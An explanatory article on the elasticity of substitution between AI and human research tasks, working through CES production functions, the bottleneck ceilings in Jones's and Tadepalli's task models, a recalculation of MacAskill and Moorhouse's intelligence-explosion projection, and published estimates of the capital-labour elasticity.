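# The elasticity of substitution between automated and human research tasks

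## What the elasticity measures and why one is the dividing line

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input to production can replace another. In research, the two inputs are the work done by AI systems and the work done by people. If AI makes its own part of the work a thousand times cheaper, research as a whole may speed up enormously, or it may barely speed up because the work left to people limits the overall speed. The outcome depends on the elasticity and on how large a part of research the AI work was to begin with. The elasticity matters most for AI research itself, where faster research yields better AI, which can then do more of the research. If that loop sustains an acceleration with computing hardware and the number of human researchers held fixed, economists call it a software intelligence explosion.

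### From research effort to progress

Growth economists start from a research production function, an equation that links the pace of progress to research effort and to how hard new ideas have become to find. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, writes it for AI research as

rate of progress = δ · R^λ · A^(1 − β)

Here A is the level of technology, R is research output (the combined result of all research work) and δ is a scaling constant. The exponent λ lies between zero and one because parallel teams partly duplicate each other's work, so ten teams make less than ten times the progress of one. The positive number β represents diminishing returns to research. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, δ · R^λ / A^β, which falls as A rises unless R rises as well.

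The evidence for diminishing returns is good. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that research effort was rising and research productivity was falling across the industries, products and firms it studied. Keeping up Moore's Law, the regular doubling of computer chip density, took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The paper expresses economic growth as falling research productivity multiplied by a rising number of researchers.

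AI enters through R, which can be measured in effective researchers, the number of human researchers who would produce the same output as the actual mix of people and AI. The simplest models treat R as a single stock, so that enough weak researchers always equal one strong one. Tadepalli objects that on this view some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The alternative is to split research into tasks. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) allows these to be broad steps, such as framing a question, collecting data and writing up the results, or narrow ones. The narrow tasks in designing a cancer drug include identifying the mutation, working out the structure of the protein, finding a compound that disrupts it, and testing that compound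 in cells, animals and people. AI can do a fraction α of the tasks, called the automated share. A task-based model also needs a rule for how the outputs of the tasks combine into R.

### The CES function

The usual answer is the CES function, short for constant elasticity of substitution. Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow introduced it to economics in 1961, as Biddle (2020), in *The Origins of the CES Production Function*, recounts. With two inputs it reads

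R = [a · X^ρ + (1 − a) · H^ρ]^(1/ρ)

X is the amount of automated work, H is the amount of human work, and a is a weight between zero and one. The exponent ρ is the substitution parameter. It carries the same information as the elasticity of substitution, σ:

ρ = (σ − 1)/σ and σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

A σ of 0.5 gives a ρ of −1, and a σ of 2 gives a ρ of 0.5. At σ = 1, ρ is zero and the formula is undefined, but its limit is the Cobb–Douglas function, X^a · H^(1 − a). Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write this out as a separate case. Notation varies by author. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, use ε for the elasticity, and Benjamin Jones uses θ for the exponent.

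The elasticity σ is the percentage change in the ratio of the two inputs when their relative price changes by one percent. If AI work becomes one percent cheaper relative to human work, a laboratory with σ = 0.5 raises its ratio of AI work to human work by half a percent, and the AI share of its budget falls. With σ = 2, the ratio rises by two percent and the AI share grows. Economists call inputs with σ below one gross complements and inputs with σ above one gross substitutes ("complements" and "substitutes" for short).

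*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Charles Jones, 2026) illustrates the extreme cases with an example. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Let X be the number of calculations and H the number of hypotheses.

At σ = 0 a finding takes calculations and hypotheses in fixed proportions, so once the hypotheses run out, further calculations add nothing. At infinite σ the two inputs add up, so a laboratory with enough computers could do without hypotheses. Cobb–Douglas (σ = 1) lies between these extremes. There are still no findings without hypotheses, but every tenfold rise in calculations multiplies the findings by the same factor. Benjamin Jones also describes the exponent as selecting a kind of average. With equal weights, R is the smaller of the two inputs at σ = 0, their harmonic mean at 0.5, their geometric mean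 at 1 and their arithmetic mean at infinity.

### A tenfold rise in the automated input

With equal weights and both inputs at 1, R is also 1. The automated input then rises to 10 while human work stays at 1. At σ = 0.5, half of 1/10 plus half of 1 is 0.55, and R is 1/0.55, or about 1.8. At σ = 1, R is √10, or about 3.2. At σ = 2, half of √10 plus half of 1 is about 2.08, and R is the square of that, or about 4.3.

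Those answers are not very far apart, but they diverge as the automated input keeps growing. At σ = 0.5, the term 1/X approaches zero and R approaches 1/0.5 = 2 without ever exceeding it, whereas at σ = 1 or above R grows without limit.

| σ | ρ | Output after a 10-fold rise | After a 1,000-fold rise | After an unlimited rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −∞ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | −2.33 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
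| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | −0.43 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.9 | −0.11 | 2.9 | 17 | 512 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4.3 | 266 | no limit |
| ∞ | 1 | 5.5 | 500 | no limit |

One is the dividing line because of how the automated input's share of total cost changes as the input grows. If each input is paid its marginal product, a one percent rise in the automated input raises output by s percent, where s is that share. In the example, s starts at one half. After the tenfold rise, it is 9% at σ = 0.5, still 50% at σ = 1, and 76% at σ = 2. When σ is below one, the share falls as the input grows, so each doubling adds less than the one before and the total gain is finite. Trammell and Korinek describe this case of complements as one where the scarcer factor holds output back. At σ = 1, every doubling multiplies output by the same factor.

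### The ceiling

The same reasoning gives a formula for the most that research output can rise. Let s be the automated input's share of cost at the start, and multiply that input by m while people put the same effort as before into each remaining task. Output then rises by the factor

[s · m^ρ + (1 − s)]^(1/ρ)

When σ is below one, ρ is negative, so m^ρ falls towards zero as m grows. That leaves (1 − s)^(1/ρ). Since 1/ρ equals −σ/(1 − σ), the ceiling is

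(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

With s at one half, this ceiling is 1.3 for σ = 0.3, 2 for σ = 0.5, 5 for σ = 0.7 and 512 for σ = 0.9. It rises so quickly because the exponent σ/(1 − σ) grows from 1 at σ = 0.5 to 9 at σ = 0.9. So if we know only that research tasks are complements, meaning that σ is below one, we still know little about how far automation can raise output. The ceiling also depends on the automated input's share of cost. At σ = 0.5, an automated input with 10% of cost can raise output by at most 11%, while one with 90% can raise it up to tenfold.

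Output can also stay far below a high limit even after the automated input has grown enormously. At σ = 0.9 and equal shares, output reaches half of its 512-fold limit only after the automated input has grown about seven billion times. After a tenfold rise in that input, output grows by a factor of 2.9 at σ = 0.9 and 3.2 at σ = 1. The dividing line at one describes what happens as the automated input grows without bound. Over any finite rise, output changes smoothly as σ passes through one, so for forecasting the effect of the next tenfold rise, the rough value of σ matters more than which side of one it is on.

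This ceiling is low partly because it assumes that people stay on the tasks they had and that the automated share stays fixed. If researchers can move from the automated tasks to the remaining ones, the ceiling rises, and its exponent becomes 1/(1 − σ) instead of σ/(1 − σ). The ceiling applies to research output, R, while the pace of progress depends on R^λ. If λ is one half, doubling R raises the pace of progress by only about 40%.

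Economists call a task that holds down the total in this way a weak link. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), σ is below one and every task is essential, so even infinite output on most tasks leaves total production finite. As a quick test for weak links in a field, Benjamin Jones proposes asking whether some important research task has improved by many orders of magnitude and, if so, whether progress exploded as a result. In economics, for example, computers now do regression arithmetic that would take a person a lifetime by hand. If progress has not exploded, Jones infers strong complementarity, with σ probably near 0.5.

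The test is weak if the improved task was only a small part of research. If arithmetic made up 5% of the cost of research, a millionfold improvement would only double output even at σ = 1. The absence of an explosion is therefore evidence against a high σ only for tasks that made up a large share of the work when the improvement began.

### From Zeira's machines to automated research

This way of thinking began with models of ordinary production, such as Zeira's (1998) *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, in which inventions reduce the labour needed to make things but raise the capital needed. *Tasks At Work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2024) traces the foundations of the task approach to that model. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones) presents a simplified version, in which output is a Cobb–Douglas combination of many tasks, and machines do the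 automated ones while workers do the others. When capital K and labour L are allocated optimally across tasks, output is proportional to K^α · L^(1 − α), where α reflects the share of tasks that machines do.

The elasticity between tasks is one here by assumption, which implies that growth and capital's share of income should both rise as automation spreads. But in the United States both were fairly stable for most of the twentieth century, even though automation continued throughout.

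Later authors changed the model. Acemoglu and Restrepo used a CES function and let firms invent new tasks for people as machines took over old ones. Aghion and colleagues kept the list of tasks fixed and set the elasticity below one. Automation then raises capital's share of income, while the falling price of what machines make lowers it, and the two effects can roughly offset each other. They connect this with Baumol's cost disease, the economist's observation that sectors with fast productivity growth, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy. Growth then depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

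Aghion and colleagues then put the same tasks into the research production function. With σ below one and a growing stock of machines, research output ends up proportional to the number of human researchers, multiplied by a factor that depends on the automated share. A one-off rise in that share raises the level of technology but, so long as ideas get harder to find, leaves long-run growth unchanged. With σ equal to one, the same rise permanently increases long-run growth. With σ above one, researchers are no longer a necessary input, so under fairly general conditions the accumulation of machines produces infinite income in finite time, even if nobody automates another task. Aghion and colleagues give this as one reason to treat σ below one as the natural case. The argument relies on that outcome being implausible, and it doesn't help determine whether σ is, for example, 0.3 or 0.9.

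### Three elasticities that are easy to confuse

The elasticity discussed so far is the one between research tasks. It measures how far abundant output on some tasks, such as writing code, can make up for scarce output on others, such as coming up with good hypotheses.

The elasticity between AI effort and human effort instead measures how well AI workers can stand in for people. Within a single task, the two may be perfect substitutes. In Tadepalli's model, as in Jones and Tonetti's, AI and human effort add together on any task that AI can do, even though the tasks are complements. Acemoglu and colleagues draw the same distinction for labour markets, where substitution within a task tends to be easy, but substitution across the whole economy also depends on many other factors, including which workers are relatively good at which tasks.

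Let L be the number of human researchers and X the AI effort available, in the same units. Tadepalli shows that, for research as a whole, the elasticity between AI and human effort equals the elasticity between tasks, σ, only while the automated share of tasks is below X/(L + X). In that range, the AI works only on automated tasks, people work only on the rest, and total research output is a CES function of X and L with elasticity σ. Above that share, people return to some of the automated tasks, and output is L + X. AI and people therefore go from being complements to being perfect substitutes, although σ between tasks is unchanged. If AI supplies nine times as much effort as people do, for example, the switch comes at an automated share of 90%.

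Jones and Tonetti identify another difference between the two numbers, for capital and labour. When machines become cheaper, firms use more of them on tasks already automated and also automate more tasks. This further automation adds to the substitution, so the elasticity between capital and labour no longer equals σ once automation has time to adjust.

Some forecasts add AI and human cognitive labour together, which assumes an infinite elasticity of substitution between them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times faster than that of people, and argues that growth in the combined total will jump once AI labour rivals human labour. Infinite elasticity is a natural assumption for AI that can do everything a researcher does, but if AI can do only part of the job, the part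 left to humans could still limit the total.

Even if AI could replace human researchers perfectly, the elasticity between cognitive labour and research compute, the computing power that runs experiments, would remain an open question. This elasticity determines whether a shortage of experiments would stall progress even with unlimited thinking. To isolate it, Whitfill and Wu model an AI that replaces human researchers perfectly, add its labour to that of people, and combine the total with research compute in a CES function. The elasticity could plausibly be high, since more thought can go into designing and choosing experiments so that each one yields more. But it could also be low, since ideas eventually need testing and the tests take a lot of computing power. At σ = 0, more thinking without more experiments would add nothing to progress.

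Tadepalli's model leaves out the experiment bottleneck. All of its compute runs the automated researchers and none runs their experiments, so a result that favours an intelligence explosion cannot rule out that a shortage of experiments would stop one.

Authors still mix up the three numbers when they choose a value for a model. For the elasticity between tasks, Tadepalli takes a figure from an earlier model of AI automation, and notes that such models draw on estimates of substitution between capital and labour across the economy. Tadepalli also cites Whitfill and Wu's estimates for research compute and research labour. Neither kind of evidence measures substitution between research tasks.

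## How a projection of effective researchers changes with the elasticity

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse project that a century of technological progress will probably take place in the decade after AI contributes as much to research as all human researchers do. Their main calculation adds AI effort to human effort. If people still have to do some research tasks, the outcome depends on the share of tasks left to them and the elasticity between tasks. The same growth in AI effort can then produce almost as much progress as in the main calculation, or only about twice the ordinary pace.

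### From computing power to research effort

MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI research effort by the number of remote human researchers who would make the same contribution. AI reaches parity when it contributes as much as doubling the number of human researchers would.

The projected growth rate of AI researchers comes from multiplying two trends. The cost of running a model of a given quality falls about tenfold a year. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (word fragments) in late 2022, and less than three years later a better model cost about $0.04. Inference compute, the computing power available for running trained models, grows about 2.5-fold a year. If developers used both gains only to run more copies of the same model, the number of AI researchers would grow 25-fold a year, while the number of human researchers grows by at most 4% a year.

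The figure of 25 leaves out some gains. Developers could run smarter models instead of more copies, and improvements made after the main training run might add another factor of three. But part of the evidence for the figure is weak. Besides the price data, MacAskill and Moorhouse rely on a rule of thumb that doubling effective training compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) halves the cost of running a model at a given level. One of the scaling results in their footnote implies that halving the cost takes four times as much effective training compute. Effective training compute grows about tenfold a year, so at that rate running costs would fall only about threefold a year, and the AI workforce would grow eightfold.

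The conservative scenario allows for a slowdown of this size. Training runs have stopped growing by the time of parity, and AI does not speed up its own software progress. Each year, efficiency still improves 2.5-fold and inference compute doubles, so AI effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold over the decade. (A later passage gives ten billion-fold for the conservative case, but the paper's table and calculation use ten million.) In the aggressive scenario, AI effort keeps growing 25-fold a year. The web version of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds a warning that the returns to scaling the main training run already seem to be diminishing faster than before.

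### From research effort to technology

MacAskill and Moorhouse convert research effort into technological progress using the research production function from the previous section, with λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4 taken from Bloom and colleagues. With these values, a research workforce growing at 4% a year sustains technological growth of 1.25% a year.

Because parallel work overlaps, making progress ten times as fast initially requires about 21.5 times as many effective researchers (10^(1/0.75)). Ideas then get harder to find ten times as fast as before, so effort has to grow by 40% a year to keep up, which is another 29-fold increase over ten years. Multiplying the two increases gives roughly 620, so MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a century of progress in a decade requires about a 600-fold rise in research effort.

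A ten million-fold rise is far above that. In the conservative scenario, they find that the level of technology ends the decade about 50 times as high as it began, equivalent to more than 300 years of progress at the ordinary rate. Solving their equation in continuous time with the stated values gives about 33 times, or 280 years. The difference is too small to affect their argument, but 280 years is the right baseline for the comparisons below.

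One of the calculation's two assumptions about substitution is that the elasticity between AI effort and human effort is infinite. This is hard to reconcile with MacAskill and Moorhouse's own description of parity as the point where AI can do *almost* all the cognitive work of research.

The other assumption concerns physical inputs such as equipment, materials and hands-on experimental work. A footnote combines cognitive and physical inputs in a Cobb–Douglas function, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 based on labour's share of R&D spending. If physical inputs stay fixed, reaching a tenfold pace takes 3.7 times more cognitive effort than before, and cognitive effort then has to grow about 43% faster to sustain it. To be safe, MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for a factor of ten. AI effort in their scenarios still easily exceeds that requirement.

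That ease depends on the elasticity of one built into the Cobb–Douglas function. With an elasticity of 0.5, the same weights and fixed physical inputs, unlimited cognitive effort would raise research output only 3.3-fold and the pace of progress only 2.5-fold. Making progress ten times as fast through cognitive effort alone would require an elasticity of at least about 0.72.

MacAskill and Moorhouse give reasons to expect a milder constraint. AI researchers could reanalyse old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and put the equivalent of millions of years of thought into designing the most useful experiments. People could move from thinking work to running experiments, and robots could later help run them. These are plausible reasons to expect a high elasticity or growing physical inputs, but they are not measurements of either.

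MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider a more pessimistic assumption, suggested by the economist Philip Trammell. If progress increasingly depends on experiments that must be run one after another, its pace may rise only with the logarithm of research effort. A ten-million-fold increase in effort would then raise annual growth from 1.5% to 19.6%, without accounting for ideas getting harder to find. They concede that their case is no longer clear under this assumption.

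### Jones's model of research tasks

Benjamin Jones starts with the budget of a single laboratory or research programme and asks how much progress each dollar buys. This depends on the share of tasks that are automated, how productive machines are at those tasks, and the elasticity between tasks, which Jones calls the strength of bottlenecks. Jones counts microscopes and centrifuges as machines, as well as AI. People can do every task, and the laboratory gives a task to a machine only if the machine gets more done per dollar.

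When machines become slightly more productive, the amount of research rises by the percentage improvement multiplied by the machines' share of research spending. Suppose machines take a third of the budget and become 1% more productive. The laboratory can then do the same work for a third of a percent less money, and the saving buys a third of a percent more research. Shifting money between tasks adds almost nothing, because the laboratory had already divided its budget in the best way. The elasticity between tasks therefore has almost no effect on the gain from a small improvement.

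It returns for large ones, because the machines' share of the budget changes as they improve. If machines start with a share s of spending and become m times as productive, the pace of progress rises by the factor

[s · m^(σ − 1) + (1 − s)]^(−1/(1 − σ))

Labour accounts for about two thirds of R&D spending in US and OECD statistics, which leaves at most a third for machines. With a machine share s of one third and σ = 0.5, machines ten times as productive raise the pace of research about 1.7-fold, and infinitely productive machines raise it 2.25-fold. One third overstates AI's share, since it includes buildings, materials and instruments. If AI can do only half of the non-labour tasks, becoming infinitely productive at them raises the pace by 44%.

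Small multiples like this could still matter a great deal. Jones points out that the same proportional increase in annual productivity growth, from 1.8% to 2.6%, would make living standards about 50 times today's after 150 years. But the 44% is an initial gain, calculated with the state of knowledge held fixed. If each advance makes the next one harder, the effect on the growth rate will shrink over time.

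Much larger gains require AI to take over tasks that people do now. Jones considers a field in which machines do half the tasks and account for a third of spending, again with σ = 0.5. If infinitely productive machines take over a quarter of the human tasks, progress speeds up fourfold. If they take over 90%, it speeds up 225-fold. A tenfold acceleration, Jones's threshold for "transformative" AI, is impossible until machines have taken over about half of the human tasks. If they take over 60%, they must become about 100 times as productive as before to reach that threshold, while at 80% a tenfold improvement is enough.

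Automating every task would also have a limited effect if the machines did not become more productive. In the same field, machines are already about four times as cost-effective as people. If they took over every remaining task at that productivity, progress would speed up only 2.25-fold.

### The ceiling when researchers move

With half the tasks automated and σ = 0.5, the fixed-effort ceiling from the previous section is two. In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2026) describes how people can concentrate on the remaining tasks when machines take over the others. The fixed-effort ceiling leaves this effect out. If everyone moves to the half that isn't automated, each task there gets twice as much human effort, so the ceiling doubles to four.

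The general formula follows in the same way. If people start out spread evenly over all tasks, the fixed-effort ceiling is (1/(1 − α))^(σ/(1 − σ)). Moving everyone to the remaining tasks multiplies the effort on each by 1/(1 − α), and with it the ceiling. Adding the exponents gives

(1/(1 − α))^(1/(1 − σ))

Tadepalli proves the same limit for AI research, and the limit also agrees with Jones's figures. In the field where machines do half the tasks and take a third of the spending, they have already raised research output to 1.78 times what people alone would achieve. Making the machines infinitely productive would multiply output by a further 2.25, bringing it to four times what people alone would achieve.

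The ceiling for half-automated research at σ = 0.5 is four if people are as good at the remaining tasks as at the ones they left, and if doubling the effort on a task doubles its output. But a programmer whose coding work disappears may not be good at choosing research directions. If only some people can do the remaining tasks well, the ceiling is between two and four.

### Effective researchers recalculated

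Tadepalli's formula for research capacity gives the number of effective researchers when AI effort is large but finite. Let L be the number of human researchers and X the AI effort, measured in the same units. AI effort spreads evenly over the automated tasks, so each gets X/α, while each remaining task gets L/(1 − α). Putting these amounts into the CES function gives

R = [α^(1/σ) · X^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − α)^(1/σ) · L^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

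Every case in the table below falls in the range where this formula applies, with α below X/(L + X).

In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, AI effort reaches 1,000 times the human workforce a little over four years after parity. Adding AI and human effort gives about 1,000 times as many effective researchers as human researchers. The table shows this multiple at lower elasticities of substitution between tasks, with the number of people held fixed.

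| Automated share (α) | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.7 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 | σ = ∞ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2.7 | 4.0 | 9.0 | 63 | 532 | 1,001 |
| 90% | 27 | 93 | 344 | 694 | 919 | 1,001 |
| 99% | 614 | 926 | 971 | 987 | 996 | 1,001 |

The choice of elasticity changes the projection by a factor of several hundred when half the tasks are automated, but by less than a factor of two when 99% are. At 99%, 1,000 units of AI effort spread over nearly all tasks come to about 1,000 per task, while the human workforce, concentrated on the last 1%, supplies 100 per task. Elasticity matters less in this case because the gap in effort per task is only tenfold and the human tasks are a small part of the whole.

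With 99% of tasks automated, the elasticity matters again if AI effort keeps growing. The ceiling is 720 at σ = 0.3, and output in the table is already close to it, but the ceiling is 10,000 at σ = 0.5 and over four million at σ = 0.7. With half the tasks automated, the ceilings are only 2.7, 4 and 10, and another thousandfold rise in AI effort would add very little.

A century of progress in a decade requires a 600-fold rise in research effort. With the human workforce fixed and AI effort unlimited, these ceilings reach 600 only if the automated share is at least 98.9% at σ = 0.3, 95.9% at σ = 0.5 and 85.3% at σ = 0.7.

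The same formula can replace simple addition in the full projection. The next table shows how much technological progress occurs in the decade after parity, measured in years of progress at the ordinary rate. It keeps the conservative scenario's fivefold annual growth in AI effort, 4% growth in human researchers and the same production function.

| Automated share (α) | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = ∞ |
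| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 18 years | 22 years | 120 years | 280 years |
| 90% | 50 years | 75 years | 250 years | 280 years |
| 99% | 120 years | 170 years | 280 years | 280 years |

MacAskill and Moorhouse assume AI that can do almost all of the cognitive work, so the row for 50% is not a fair test of their claim. If "almost all" means 99%, the projection still gives a century of progress in a decade, even at σ = 0.3. If it means 90%, the decade still brings 50 to 75 years of progress at the lower elasticities. At σ = 1, automating half the tasks is enough to produce a century of progress in a decade.

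So the projection is less fragile than the low ceilings for half-automated research suggest, but it depends on whether 90% or 99% of research is automated, which is hard to measure. The table holds the automated share fixed for ten years, but the ceiling would rise if AI kept taking over tasks during the decade. The table also leaves out physical inputs, which could limit progress even if AI did all the thinking.

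### Differences between fields and the double bottleneck

Jones recommends applying the task model to one field at a time because the automated share varies so much between fields. A superintelligent AI could speed up progress enormously in pure mathematics or software design, where nearly all the work is cognitive. It might speed up drug development and particle physics only modestly, because they rely heavily on experiments.

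AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is Jones's main example of a large improvement in a narrow task. It solved a problem that had been slow and expensive for people to work on, but a protein's shape is only one thing a drug designer needs. In the San Francisco talk, Jones expects AlphaFold to help discover cancer drugs, but not to make their discovery anywhere near ten times as fast.

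Jones suggests measuring the automated share in a field with AI benchmarks that break real research into parts. PaperBench, for example, divides the replication of 20 machine learning papers into 8,316 separately graded tasks. The best AI system in the original 2025 study managed 21% of the replication work. That score is weak evidence about current systems, but researchers could use the method to measure α directly, and could estimate σ by varying the effort on some of the tasks and observing how the final result changes.

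Averaging the scores on such a benchmark can mislead, however. An average suits an exam, where a correct answer makes up for a wrong one, but a fault in 2% of a rocket's parts can destroy the whole vehicle. Jones argues that if failure at any one task ruins the project, σ can be at most one. For a more exact value, he relies on earlier work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor that covered hundreds of scientific and technological fields and put the typical σ near 0.5. But that work compared teams of different people, so it shows how far a strong colleague makes up for a weak one. This may differ from how far cheap AI work on some tasks makes up for scarce human work on others.

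Even a large acceleration in some fields may not carry over to the whole economy. Jones calls this the problem of double bottlenecks. Slow tasks hold back a field, and slow fields hold back the economy, because people need the products of many fields and cannot easily replace one with another. Similarly, a cure for cancer would extend lives by a limited amount if heart disease and dementia remained.

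Computing is an extreme example of this pattern. Jones estimates that calculations per dollar have risen by a factor of about 10^17 over the past fifty years, while productivity across the US economy has only about tripled. As computing became cheap, its share of spending stayed small, and most spending went to things that improved slowly, such as restaurant meals, education and construction.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue instead that overall progress depends on the average rate across areas of technology, so a century's worth could come from mathematics, computer science and computational biology even if medicine and particle physics made no progress. That may be true if progress is measured by the number of discoveries, but it is less convincing for productivity because of Baumol's cost disease. They acknowledge in a footnote that fast-improving sectors can shrink. Since their calculation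 measures technology by productivity, a low elasticity between sectors would reduce the 280 years even if AI completely automated research in the fields where it works best.

Some economists who have studied AI research specifically are less sure that bottlenecks will constrain it. In a research note, two staff members of METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, list shortages of data, computing power and experiments among the reasons an acceleration could fade. They do not consider the evidence for any of these reasons overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

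## Estimates from factories, national accounts and R&D spending

As Tadepalli notes, no direct estimate of the elasticity between research tasks exists. Forecasters have instead borrowed from studies of ordinary production, where economists have estimated the elasticity between capital and labour thousands of times. A few studies of research itself examine how well equipment or computing power can make up for a shortage of researchers.

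### How economists estimate an elasticity

Capital (K) means the machines, buildings and equipment that firms use, and labour (L) means the hours their staff work. Let w be the wage and r the rental price of capital, which is the cost of using a machine for a year. If firms keep their costs as low as possible, a CES function implies

log(K/L) = constant + σ · log(w/r) + (1 − σ) · log(A_L/A_K)

where A_L and A_K are the productivity of labour and of capital. If productivity stays the same, σ is the slope of a line. When wages rise 10% relative to the cost of machines and firms respond with 5% more machines per worker, σ is about 0.5. Economists fit lines like this to data on years, industries, firms or countries with different relative prices.

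The main difficulty is the productivity term, because nobody observes A_L and A_K directly. Suppose better schooling makes workers 10% more productive and their wages rise 10% as a result. The wage term then raises machines per worker by σ times 10%, and the productivity term raises it by (1 − σ) times 10%. The total is 10% whatever σ is, so a regression that leaves out productivity will give an elasticity of one. Comparisons between countries are especially prone to this error, since workers in rich countries earn more and produce more.

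Random errors in the price data, by contrast, pull the slope towards zero. Wages are fairly easy to observe, but most firms own their machines, so economists have to construct a rental price from interest rates, depreciation and the price of equipment.

Economists can also estimate σ from one input at a time, by looking at how output per worker varies with wages or how output per unit of capital varies with the rental price. The two methods should agree, but *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2021) found that estimates from wages average 1.1 and estimates from the rental price average 0.5. Unmeasured productivity in the wage data and errors in the rental price would both produce a gap in this direction.

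### Capital and labour

Those averages come from a meta-analysis of 3,186 estimates in 121 published studies. About three quarters of the estimates lie between zero and one, and 21% are above one. With equal weight on each study, the mean is 0.9, which seems close enough to one to justify the Cobb–Douglas function that most economic models use.

Gechert and colleagues argue that selective publication inflates this mean. Noise can produce negative elasticities, which make little economic sense, so a researcher who finds one will probably try another method or leave the result out. Noise also produces estimates that are much too high, but these look plausible and get published. By one of the paper's calculations, a positive elasticity is six times as likely as a negative one to appear in a published study. Suspiciously, 30 estimates fall just above the usual threshold for statistical significance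 and only 9 fall just below it.

To correct for this, Gechert and colleagues compare each estimate with its standard error. The less precise estimates are systematically higher. Without selection, they would err in both directions and match the precise ones on average. Extending the trend back to a standard error of zero gives a mean elasticity of about 0.5, and four more complex corrections give between 0.43 and 0.55. Two further methods, which allow for a study's design affecting both its estimate and its precision, give 0.28 and 0.42.

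The paper's best-known figure, 0.3, also depends on two judgements about method. Gechert and colleagues prefer comparisons between industries to comparisons between countries, and they prefer methods that use the rental price of capital. The resulting estimate has a 95% upper limit of 0.6.

The preference for industry data is easy to defend because of the problem with productivity across countries. The preference for the rental price is more debatable, because errors in that price would make the elasticity look too low, but methods that estimate several equations together give results similar to those from the rental price alone. Correcting only for publication bias gives an elasticity of about 0.5, and getting to 0.3 also requires some trust in the capital data. The correction for publication bias matters far more for the ceiling on research output, which falls steeply as the elasticity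 drops from 0.9 to 0.5 and only a little as it drops from 0.5 to 0.3.

Jones and Tonetti cite two more recent studies in support of a low value, and both estimates fall within or near this range. Oberfield and Raval (2021) used data on individual plants to estimate an elasticity of 0.5 to 0.7 for US manufacturing. Their estimate includes changes in the mix of machines and workers inside each plant and shifts in production between plants that rely on machines to different degrees. Young (2025) estimated about 0.4 to 0.5 using US industry accounts and a production function with capital, labour and intermediate inputs (the goods and services that firms buy from other firms).

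The most prominent estimate above one is about 1.3, from Karabarbounis and Neiman (2014), who were trying to explain why labour's share of income had fallen in much of the world. They pointed to the falling price of investment goods over the same period. If the elasticity is above one, firms respond to cheaper capital by buying so much more of it that labour's share falls. With an elasticity below one, cheaper capital would have raised labour's share instead.

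Gechert and colleagues report that Glover and Short (2020) traced Karabarbounis and Neiman's high estimate to biases in the method. The estimate also relied on differences between countries, the type of evidence Gechert and colleagues trust least. Labour's share can fall for other reasons even when the elasticity is low. If machines take over tasks from people, capital's share rises whether or not capital and labour are good substitutes across tasks.

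### What happened to computers' share of income

Computers are a test case for what happens when one kind of capital improves far faster than everything else. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as a chip in the 1970s. Jones and Tonetti found that the share of US private business income going to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%.

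Jones and Tonetti interpret the fall as a sign that the elasticity between tasks is below one. With an elasticity above one, cheaper computing should have raised computers' share of income, and the spread of computers to new tasks should have raised it further. The fall is therefore evidence against an elasticity above one, at least for computers in the economy as a whole.

The size of the fall is harder to reconcile with a σ as low as 0.3. If computers kept doing the same tasks, the ratio of their income to all other income would change in proportion to their relative price raised to the power 1 − σ. If, for illustration, computing had become 100 times cheaper relative to other inputs after 2000, computers' share would have fallen from 4.3% to less than 0.2% at σ = 0.3. A fall to only 3.0% would imply a σ of about 0.92.

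Computers also took on new tasks over time, including much of retail, banking, advertising and communication, and each new use raised their share of income. An elasticity of 0.3 with a lot of new automation can produce the same 3.0% as an elasticity of 0.9 with very little. Distinguishing these cases requires measuring how many tasks computers took over, as well as their income share. The share rose in the late 1990s, when computing was already getting cheaper quickly, which suggests that new uses can have a large effect.

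### From capital and labour to tasks

In a task model, new automation also affects studies of capital and labour. The ratio of capital to labour in Jones and Tonetti's model is

K/L = (w/r)^σ · T

where σ is the elasticity between tasks and T measures how much of production consists of machine tasks compared with human tasks. Cheaper machines raise the first factor by σ percent for each percent of the price change, but they also raise T, because firms automate more tasks. The total response is therefore at least as large as σ, which makes the elasticity between capital and labour an upper bound on the elasticity between tasks.

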